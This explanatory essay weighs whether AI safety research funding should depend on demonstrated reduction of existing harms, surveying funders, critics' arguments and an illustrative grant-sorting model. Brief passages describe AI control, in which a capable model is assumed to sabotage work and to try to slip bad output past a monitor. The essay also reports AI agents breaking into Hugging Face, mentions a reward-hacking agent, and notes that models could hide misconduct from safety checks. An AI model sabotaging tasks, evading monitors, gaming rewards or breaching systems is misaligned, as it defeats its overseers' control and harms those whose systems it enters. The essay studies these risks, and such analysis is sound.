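# Whether AI safety research funding should depend on demonstrated reduction of existing harms

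## The proposal and the money it would govern

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, by accident, by misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of it concerns systems already in use, and some concerns far more capable future systems, whose dangers may arrive late, take an unexpected form or never appear. A small group of philanthropists pays for much of the work on future systems, and they expect to commit well over a billion dollars to the field in 2026.

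Some critics argue that safety researchers should have to show they can reduce harms AI causes today before they receive that money. Supporters of long-term work reply that nobody can demonstrate a reduction in a danger that does not yet exist, and that general understanding has to come before remedies.

### Present harms and future ones

Existing harms are harms that AI systems already cause and that someone can document. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of the thief. The Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality in a system that flagged childcare benefit claims as risky, and the national data protection authority fined it for discrimination in 2021. OpenAI now faces several lawsuits alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT drove people to suicide or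 created harmful delusions in people with no earlier mental illness, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. These are allegations, so the harms do not clearly count as documented. A funder who wanted to count a reduction in such harm would first have to decide how much of it the chatbot had caused.

Long-term safety research addresses dangers from AI systems more capable than those now in use. One example is AI control, in which researchers assume, as a worst case, that a capable model will try to sabotage the work its users give it, and build checks around it. A weaker model that they trust might read everything the capable model produces and pass the most suspicious pieces to a human. A separate team then has the capable model try its best to get bad work past these checks, and counts how often it succeeds. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work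 on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, names the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research as a pioneer of this work.

Foundational research is meant to produce general understanding that later remedies could rest on, but it does not yet promise any remedy. Much of it concerns alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not answer it alone. They showed that in an idealised version, with perfect debaters and a judge able to check only short steps, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a mathematical class that includes many problems thought to be far too hard for the judge to solve unaided. This result does not protect anyone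 until someone establishes whether real people and models behave like the idealised ones.

The line between present and future harm is not fixed. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to calling bias and discrimination "short term" problems, because they will not go away soon, and question calling loss of control over AI systems "long term", because it could do serious harm within a decade. They also point out that reserving the word "safety" for human extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

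An incident in July 2026 supported the point about timing. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood was one of two outside organisations OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Researchers who had studied misbehaving agents as a future danger now had an existing harm to work on. A funder applying the rule to Redwood in June and again in August could have reached different answers.

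### The results requirement and its versions

Under the results requirement, funders would give no money to long-term safety research until someone has shown a reduction in existing harms. A funder could look for results from the field as a whole, the applicant, or the particular project. It could treat results as a precondition, rejecting any application without them regardless of its other merits, or as one factor in a score. A milder arrangement reserves a fixed share of the budget for present harms and leaves the rest unrestricted.

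The proposal's effect depends heavily on its wording, as one real grant shows. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The points and percentages in the table are illustrative.

| Version of the requirement | Would the institute get its $10 million? |
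|---|---|
| Strict precondition on the whole field | Yes, if safety research anywhere has reduced an existing harm. If not, no long-term project gets anything. |
| Strict precondition on the applicant | No. A new institute has no past work, and Tsimerman made his name in number theory. |
| Strict precondition on the project | No, unless the mathematicians first produce results on a system in use. |
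| Scoring factor worth 20 points of 100, pass mark 70 | Possibly. With no points for harm reduction, it needs 70 of the remaining 80. |
| 30 per cent of the budget fixed for present harms | Yes, if it beats the other long-term proposals competing for the remaining 70 per cent. |

The strict rule becomes lenient if it is applied to the whole field, because one group's success would make every applicant eligible, including those with poor ideas and no connection to that success. Applying the rule to each applicant would favour established organisations. Redwood could at least cite the Hugging Face investigation, but finding out why a harm happened does not by itself reduce it, so a strict funder might turn Redwood down as well.

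Under the project version, a funder would have to accept a pilot study, or pay a small sum first and hold back the rest, because no project can show results before it starts. That may suit an engineering project that already has a working system, but it suits work on a theorem much less well. It would also slow funding. Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a pilot that measures harm in a deployed system takes much longer.

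A fixed share would not require anyone to demonstrate results, so it is more a rival to the results requirement than a form of it. It belongs in the discussion because many people who complain about long-term funding would be content with it.

### How the dispute developed

Doubts about evidence go back to around 2011, when charity evaluators began to look at the field. GiveWell, which recommends charities for what they have demonstrably achieved, examined the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with future AI, and GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against funding it in 2012. Yet a project inside GiveWell later grew, through a partnership with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, into the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which funds more AI safety research than any other philanthropy.

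Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had been a bit sceptical of the AI work when he joined to research global health. As he recalls, the reasoning about ten years ago was that a low probability of a very big outcome justified the attention. That argument does not depend on results, and a strict results requirement would have ruled out the grants it led to.

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers replied that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

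Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints of both camps, while insisting that the two-camp picture is a caricature. Critics of work on future AI risks cite a lack of evidence for the supposed danger, the field's narrow and privileged membership, and a flow of money and talent away from present harms. Those worried about future systems complained in reply that critics dismissed the risk without sound arguments, and compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Some of them also deny that money and talent are skewed away from present harms, and researchers have since tried to test whether the two kinds of work compete.

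In that account, the critics mostly object to how funding is divided and who has the right to set priorities. Giving present harms a larger share would partly address their objections. Requiring researchers to demonstrate reduced harm before receiving any long-term grant is a much harsher demand, and few authors defend it in print.

By late 2025 the funding had drawn a different kind of criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured and cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the groups that warn of AI catastrophe and their donors. This criticism and the one from 2023 are aimed at the same funding but have little else in common. Someone who thinks the fears are overblown may want less spending on long-term safety without wanting more spending on people harmed by algorithms.

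The break-in at Hugging Face and a jump in spending both came in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. It gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donors and want the field to be ready for them. Neither reason is that earlier grants reduced harm, although Berger did tell Smith that the early bets had "aged really well".

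### Who pays, and to whom they answer

Manifund, a platform for small grants, maintains the fullest list of philanthropic funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These are the list's largest entries as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
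| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |

With the smaller funders included, the totals are roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both are uncertain. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, since one funder on the list may give to another. The OpenAI Foundation's entry is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Macroscopic's figure is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare.

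Even for the best-documented row, neither of the two figures for 2025 isolates long-term research. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million and Manifund's is $409 million. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly, while Coefficient counted commitments in its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work. Coefficient's 2026 grants also include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress and doesn't develop remedies. The results requirement would therefore govern some fraction of the billion, but nobody has published how large that fraction is.

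Fortune reported Weiss-Blatt's earlier estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI (the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity). That sum covers many years. Her October 2026 map shows a total of about $2.9 billion, but this combines past grants with projected ones, so it is neither a record of spending nor an annual budget.

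The figure of $40 billion a year, which Berger gave to Smith, is a forecast of new donors' giving to all causes, not just AI safety. It starts from an estimate that stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and assumes that the donors would spend a tenth of that each year. Anthropic has since listed, in November 2026, but its shareholders have not promised to spend at that rate or to fund safety.

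Coefficient answers chiefly to its donors. Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Other donors also have some say, since they supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round for 2026, of which Moskovitz provides $29 million and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provides the rest. A handful of people could therefore impose a results requirement on most of the philanthropic money, or refuse one, and no voter or customer could overrule them. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends this freedom. He argues that philanthropy should back causes that have a strong ethical case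 but would not win a majority vote or succeed in a market.

The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case. It is a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under a programme he runs. The programme covers both the control of AI models and AI's effect on young people, so one budget pays for work on long-term and present dangers. The foundation is legally accountable to its board and to state attorneys general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits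 on Edge* (2026) reported that other nonprofits doubt its independence from the company.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that reliance on money from AI fortunes also makes independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly dependent on their valuations. Coefficient has tried to limit part of this problem by giving its shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports.

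Governments spend less, at least where they publish figures. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, plans to give the UK AI Security Institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. This money covers all the institute's work, including tests of current models. The institute also helps run the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It says the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with up to £1 million available to each. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Ministers and legislators can question all this spending in public. They could also make it conditional on results, so a formal rule is most likely to be adopted for government money.

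AI companies probably spend a great deal on safety, but the totals above exclude their internal budgets. Zaremba writes of "substantial resources" and gives no number. Companies' contributions to outside research are easier to see. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. The managers who decide on such spending answer to shareholders, and to courts and regulators when something goes wrong. That pressure comes mostly from present harms. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's for-profit arm, already facing the lawsuits over ChatGPT, offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health. A results requirement would not affect that money.

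## The arguments for and against a results requirement

Few authors defend the strict rule, so anyone arguing for it has to rely on premises from people who wanted something milder. Most of those people wrote in 2023, in response to either the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems or a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The statement, published in May, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Opponents of the rule also have to rely on arguments made for other purposes, and some of their best points come from a paper about regulation.

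### Feedback and track records

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the May statement by asking why anyone would trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling the present ones. A supporter of the results requirement can build two separate arguments on this question.

The argument from feedback is that researchers find their mistakes by trying something, observing the result and correcting it. Nobody can try a remedy on a system that does not exist, so research on future systems lacks this feedback and can stay wrong for years while looking productive. Working to reduce a harm that is already happening would provide it. Lazar and colleagues come close to this argument when they urge people to concentrate on what they can study, understand and control, meaning existing systems, their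 immediate successors and the societies that use them. A 2023 essay in The Conversation criticizes alignment research for typically having vague objectives, such as "provably beneficial" systems. Vague objectives make the problem worse because nobody can tell when the work has failed.

The premise that nobody can try anything yet is weak. Researchers in AI control already get a measured result each time they test their checks on a current model. Other people can check a mathematician's proof, and an experimenter can run debates between models in front of human judges. These methods are artificial, and a remedy that does well in a staged test may do badly in the world, but they still provide feedback. A funder has good reason to turn down a project whose researchers have no way to discover that they are wrong, but checking whether harm to real people has fallen is only one way to find out.

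The argument from track records is that stronger systems will be at least as hard to control as today's, so a method that cannot control today's systems is unlikely to work on their successors, and funders should stop paying for it. This comes closer than any other argument to justifying a strict condition, because a method's failure is a reason to withhold its funding altogether.

This argument only covers methods that somebody has tried. A researcher who has never worked on biased hiring software has not failed at fixing it, and Lazar and colleagues' complaint was about unwillingness, not inability. The first premise is also false for some methods. Debate needs two systems good enough to find the flaws in each other's arguments, so it could fail with weak models and work with strong ones. Other methods may work only with weak models. A present-day model may pass a safety check because it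 lacks the skill to hide misconduct, and a funder who relied on that success would be backing a method that fails once models gain that skill.

How much a past success predicts depends on how closely the old problem resembles the new one. The resemblance is fairly close for audits. They have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and an essay in TIME argues that independent audits of AI laboratories could also catch systems that subvert human control or copy themselves. A group's record of good audits is therefore relevant to both problems. A group that cut wrongful arrests by persuading police to demand a second piece of evidence may have done more good than the auditors, but it would have shown much less about its ability to control an autonomous agent.

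### The claims of people harmed now

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter had ignored people such as immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

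The moral argument is that limited money should go first to identifiable people who are already suffering serious harm, many of whom were badly off to begin with. On this view, they have a stronger claim to help than unknown people who may never suffer anything. Bristow and colleagues connect this view with prioritarian ethics, in which a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. They contrast it with the mainly utilitarian values of alignment research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations.

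But someone who expects a disaster within ten years is worried largely about people alive today. The immigrants and gig workers on the list are among them, and they would probably have the least protection. A prioritarian could therefore support long-term safety research if the danger seemed likely enough. Bristow and colleagues think disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is forms one of the root differences between the camps, and this disagreement probably explains their funding preferences more than any difference in ethics does.

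Even if the argument is right about where money should go, the rule only excludes some recipients and doesn't direct the money to others. A donor who turns down a mathematician might give the money to people harmed by algorithms, to a malaria charity, or to nobody. Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation that enforces transparency, not a condition on grants, and they held the companies that build the tools responsible for making them safe. Requiring the mathematician to reduce the harm first would shift part of that responsibility to someone who did not help cause it.

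### Promises that nobody can check

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, is more concerned with accountability. It argues that a promise only binds people if others can check it while those people can still be held responsible. The benefits of long-term safety research would come at some distant, unspecified date, so people who promise them can take credit now and never have to answer for the results.

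*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch's position paper (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that AI companies lose nothing in the near term by talking about the distant danger of superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans in most domains). Their profits continue if it stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. Talking about this danger can also make companies look responsible while they avoid questions about present harm. Lazar and colleagues were similarly suspicious of industry leaders who want to profit from a dangerous technology and also be trusted to protect people from it.

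Funders already have ways to hold grantees accountable. They can pay in stages, require grantees to publish failures as well as successes, and hire outsiders to repeat the work. If a grantee doesn't run an experiment by the promised date, the funder will soon know. Evidence that the grantee once made a chatbot less harmful would be a poor substitute for these checks. The accountability argument is strongest against AI companies, which sell the product they warn about, but a results requirement would not apply to research they fund themselves.

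### Disputes about the danger itself

If the long-term danger is not real, or is very unlikely, there is little point in arguing about the conditions for funding work on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has examined one of the main arguments that it is real. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the argument in a version by Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070:

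1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

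The third and fourth claims usually rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that power's usefulness is not enough to show that agents would seek it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. Carlsmith's argument requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

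One defence of the stronger claim is that training has gone wrong before. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such things happen, but replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that language models understand that instructions have limits. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

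Another defence rests on a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that situations with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards. They define power, roughly, as the best future reward the agent can expect from its current situation, averaged over the ways rewards might be assigned.

A small example shows what "most" means here. Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room. A robot that chooses only by the reward of its final outcome would avoid shutdown in those four.

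Thorstad's counterexample replaces the single shutdown state with a larger set of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around but never leave. If Dreamland has four states in the example above, four of the six outcomes are harmless, so by the same counting method most reward assignments favour entering Dreamland. Either designers have an easy fix for the danger, or counting states is little help in predicting what a trained agent will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. Training does not assign values at random, so an agent that prefers shutdown to hurting people need not arise by chance.

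These are good objections to a particular argument, but they do not show that the danger is small, and a funder can reasonably pay to reduce an unproven risk. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what a system will do during a long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far more capable than the one with the bucket, although their break-in was very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

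Thorstad concludes that the level of international concern should have "a correspondingly strong argument" behind it, and that doubts about AI risk make causes such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. He does not propose a results requirement, and one would not answer his objection. If a laboratory halved the number of wrongful arrests, Carlsmith's fourth claim would be just as uncertain. Settling that claim requires studying how training shapes the goals of capable systems. This is long-term safety research, so the strict rule would cut off funding for work that could show the fears to be mistaken.

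### Harms that have not happened, and harms that are hard to measure

The usual objection to the requirement is that nobody can show a harm has fallen before it occurs. This is true, but the requirement is to reduce existing harms, and researchers can show that those have fallen. Opponents must also argue that success against existing harms is a poor guide to success against later ones. Whether it is varies from project to project, as the examples of the auditors and the police showed.

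An objection about timing is stronger. Loi and colleagues quote the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that some solutions "need to be started well in advance". Suppose a remedy takes eight years to develop and the danger arrives in ten. If researchers must first spend three years showing results on existing harms, the remedy comes a year late. A critic can reply that nobody knows any of these numbers, and that the same reasoning would justify starting work on almost anything. Both points are fair, but a formal model can at least show which numbers matter.

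In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch. When failures are rare and sudden, a long run without one is weak evidence of safety. Supporters of a results requirement can also draw on the case, because the warnings concerned a specific part, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and engineers had already seen damage to seals on earlier flights. A funder could fairly ask long-term researchers to identify a mechanism and some early signs of it, without asking for a reduction in harm.

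Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned that evidence builds up fastest about things that are easy to measure. A funder who pays only for demonstrated reductions will therefore favour harms that are easy to measure, whether or not they are the worst. They note that today's language models can be trained relatively easily not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but keep expressing subtler biases in how they describe different people. A grantee could report a large fall in openly harmful statements without reducing these subtler biases.

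Safety benchmarks have a related weakness. They are proxies, used because the thing people care about is harder to measure. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could therefore improve its safety score by building a more capable model.

Their paper is about laws, so applying it to grants takes an extra step. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register large models or report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. A research grant is similar in that it also produces evidence. The comparison is imperfect because ten million dollars spent on research cannot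 be used to help anyone else, while registering a model costs very little.

Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more proof to delay action. That history should worry people who want funding tied to documented present harm. The paper quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, saying that there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". If officials with that view ran a funding programme, they could reject most discrimination research by applying a strict standard of evidence.

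Supporters of the requirement can answer that a reduction in harm could be demonstrated by court findings, interviews and case studies as well as by numbers. Accepting such evidence would remove much of the bias towards what is easy to measure. It would also leave much more to the funder's judgement, making the rule less strict than it looks.

### Who else pays, and what researchers still need to understand

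Companies have their own reasons to fix present harms, because victims sue, regulators issue fines, customers leave and newspapers report the problems. OpenAI's offer of money for mental health research suggests that this pressure works. Nobody can sue over a future catastrophe, and a company that prevents one shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors. This is why the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes safety as a common good in which companies have too little incentive to invest. If all this is right, a philanthropist's next dollar has a larger counterfactual effect (the change it makes compared with what would have happened without it) when it goes to long-term work.

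The Future of Life Institute (2018) went further and denied that the two kinds of work were rivals. It argued that their funding pools were both growing and hardly overlapped, and that they attracted different people. The long-term field was very small then, but it is now expected to receive more than a billion dollars a year, so donors can no longer assume that it is the neglected side. Researchers have used experiments to test the separate question of whether the two compete for public attention.

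Companies may not take care of present harms. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Lawsuits work best for people who know that an algorithm harmed them and can find a lawyer. A bereaved family with a chat log has a better chance than a job applicant who never learns why the software rejected her. The argument that others will pay to address present harms should therefore be made harm by harm, and for some harms it will fail.

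The remaining argument against the requirement is that some AI failures have causes nobody understands, and fixing them reliably requires foundational research into those causes. A funder who demands a fix before funding that research may therefore never get one. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* makes a version of this argument. The lab works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and wants investment in a science that helps people understand why AI goes wrong and what they should fix.

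Researchers can claim that any project lays foundations, even one that leads nowhere, and this argument gives a donor no way to tell the difference. A donor can partly test the claim by checking whether the new understanding lets anyone predict something about a model that they could not predict before. Donors can also learn from the histories of other sciences how often basic research proved useful. Lazar and Nelson argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, can limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. On that view, a foundational programme made up entirely of mathematics would miss much of the knowledge needed, because not all of it is technical.

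### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

One argument for long-term funding relies on a grant's expected value, which is the probability that it makes the difference multiplied by what is at stake. Suppose the future could contain 10,000 trillion people, and a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is ten million lives, more than almost any ordinary charity could offer for the same money. If a critic says the probability is a thousand times too high, a supporter can propose a future with a thousand times as many people and get the same answer. If this argument worked, doubts about the evidence could never be large enough to matter, a results requirement would always be a mistake, and the other arguments for long-term funding would be unnecessary.

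Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in this reasoning are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they should not be treated like frequencies observed over many trials. They also argue that human rights do not add up into a quantity that a large enough number can outweigh, and that the method may favour risks with short, simple chains of causes. They describe another route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy and this leads to a failure to cooperate against serious threats. They think this route is about as plausible as misaligned AI and say it gets far less attention, though they admit that their suspicion of bias needs empirical research. The essay in The Conversation compares the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of heaven and hell is enough to settle whether to believe in God.

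A simpler objection is that when the estimated change in risk is one in a billion, nobody can tell whether a grant lowers or raises it. Safety research might speed up AI development slightly and raise the risk by the same amount. The multiplication would then give an enormous loss instead of an enormous gain, and there is no evidence to choose between them.

Rejecting the argument also has consequences that look odd. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who refuses to accept ever longer odds for ever larger prizes must either sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large improvement in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning it, or hold that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Most people can probably accept the first of these.

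Many supporters of long-term safety research also reject the argument, chiefly because they don't think they need it. They believe the risk is a few per cent or more within the lifetimes of people now alive. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Loi and colleagues use 1 per cent in their own illustration, and at that level their objection to imaginary trillions loses much of its force, though their objection to the source of the number still holds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI Snake Oil*, calling estimates of such risks meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Moreover, a grant buys only a change in the risk. That change may be tiny even when the risk is large, and so far no one has measured one.

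### From more weight to a strict condition

Each argument for the requirement supports some change in how funders behave, but needs at least one more premise to justify making demonstrated results a strict precondition for funding.

| Argument | What it supports as it stands | What a strict precondition would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Research without feedback goes astray | Preferring projects that can discover their own errors | That only a fall in real harm can reveal those errors |
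| People harmed now have a stronger claim | A larger budget for present harms | That the claim has absolute priority, and that refused money would reach them |
| Nobody can check distant promises | Staged payments and published failures | That funders cannot check any nearer promise either |
| Methods that fail now will fail later | Tests on current systems | That the method already applies to systems in use, and to a harm like the one it is meant for |
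| The danger is in dispute | A smaller long-term budget, or research on the dispute | That reducing present harms would help to settle it |

Most of the added premises are hard to believe, but the one about methods is sometimes true. A team that presents its monitor as a way to catch misbehaving agents can try it on the agents companies use now. A funder could reasonably refuse to pay for a bigger version until the monitor had caught some, but that condition would apply to only one kind of engineering project.

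Most of the critics asked for much less than a precondition. Lazar and colleagues wanted "more weight" for urgent risks, but in the same essay they endorsed the precautionary principle and steps to anticipate dangers that have not yet appeared. The writer in The Conversation wanted society to deal with existing harms "first of all", which sounds stricter, but also accepted that alignment research may be useful.

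*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that people judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between, for example, work on bias and work on advanced systems. A funder who followed this advice would not reject a project for addressing a future harm. Evidence of past success would still count in a project's favor, since it is one of the project's merits, much as it would under a scoring system. The paper does not specify how much it should count, which is most of what funders disagree about.

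AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making superintelligence the sole focus. It wants work on rights and accountability that deals with concrete harms while putting guardrails in place for an uncertain future. Loi and colleagues think that near-term and long-term research could in principle inform each other, but that this breaks down when one side treats existential risk as categorically more important, because no present harm can then compete. This fairly describes someone who weighs existential risk by counting trillions of future people, but it fits less well with someone who worries about a few per cent chance of disaster in the 2030s, because they can compare that risk with other threats to the same population.

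Bristow and colleagues point out that both camps seem to assume design flaws built into AI today will be harder to reverse later. This shared assumption gives even a donor focused on the future a reason to care about present systems. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which builds on Lazar and Nelson's article, also finds a good deal of overlap in what the two camps want.

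Narayanan's focus has changed since he signed the 2023 reply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they would spend less time on the present impacts of AI and more on its medium-term future. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) then launched a nonprofit research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

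STABL plans to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, and to track whether AI is starting to automate AI research. The tracking concerns the future, and a strict precondition would probably have kept a new organisation like this from getting money for it. Kapoor and colleagues' approach would change which long-term projects get funded, and some resilience work, such as fixing software flaws faster, would also help against present attacks. But their approach also has a problem of evidence, because nobody can show that a society has become better at surviving a shock that has not yet happened.

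## A worked model of the requirement

A funder who adopts a results requirement is using past results as a test of which proposals will work. The test can pass a project that later fails or reject one that would have succeeded. The arithmetic in the next two subsections shows when the test is worth using despite these errors. The numbers of proposals, pass rates, costs and waiting times are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI safety research.

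### Sorting a hundred proposals

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals for long-term safety research, all asking for the same amount. Ten would succeed, meaning they would lead to something that reduces a later danger, but the funder can't tell which. It asks every applicant to show a reduction in an existing harm. Of the ten applicants whose proposals would succeed, 40 per cent can do this, compared with 20 per cent of the other 90. So 22 proposals pass, 4 that would succeed and 18 that wouldn't.

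If the funder has money for only 22 grants, the test helps. One proposal in ten is good, so choosing 22 at random would produce 2.2 successes on average, while choosing with the test produces 4. The test still rejects most of the good proposals, and 18 of the 22 grants fail.

If a funder can instead afford all 100 grants, funding everything produces 10 successes. Applying the test saves 78 grants but loses 6 of those successes. That is 13 grants saved for each success lost, so the test is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than 13 grants. Someone who thinks a success would noticeably lower the chance of a global catastrophe will value it far more than that, but someone who doubts that alignment research will ever matter much, or who has a very good alternative use for the money, may not.

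With money for 50 grants, a strict precondition still lets only 22 proposals through. It produces 4 successes and leaves 28 grants unused, while 50 random grants would produce 5 successes on average. The funder can do better than both by treating results as a preference, funding the 22 proposals that passed and then picking 28 at random from the other 78, 6 of which are good. The extra grants add 28 × 6/78, or about 2.2 successes on average, for a total of about 6.2.

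| Money available for | Random choice | Strict precondition | Proposals that passed first, then others at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 grants | 2.2 successes | 4 | 4 |
| 50 grants | 5 | 4, with 28 grants unspent | 6.2 |
| 100 grants | 10 | 4, with 78 grants unspent | 10 |

The strict rule therefore makes the most sense when money is scarce. Philanthropic spending on AI safety may more than triple in 2026. That would probably move the larger funders further down the table, unless the number of good proposals grows as fast.

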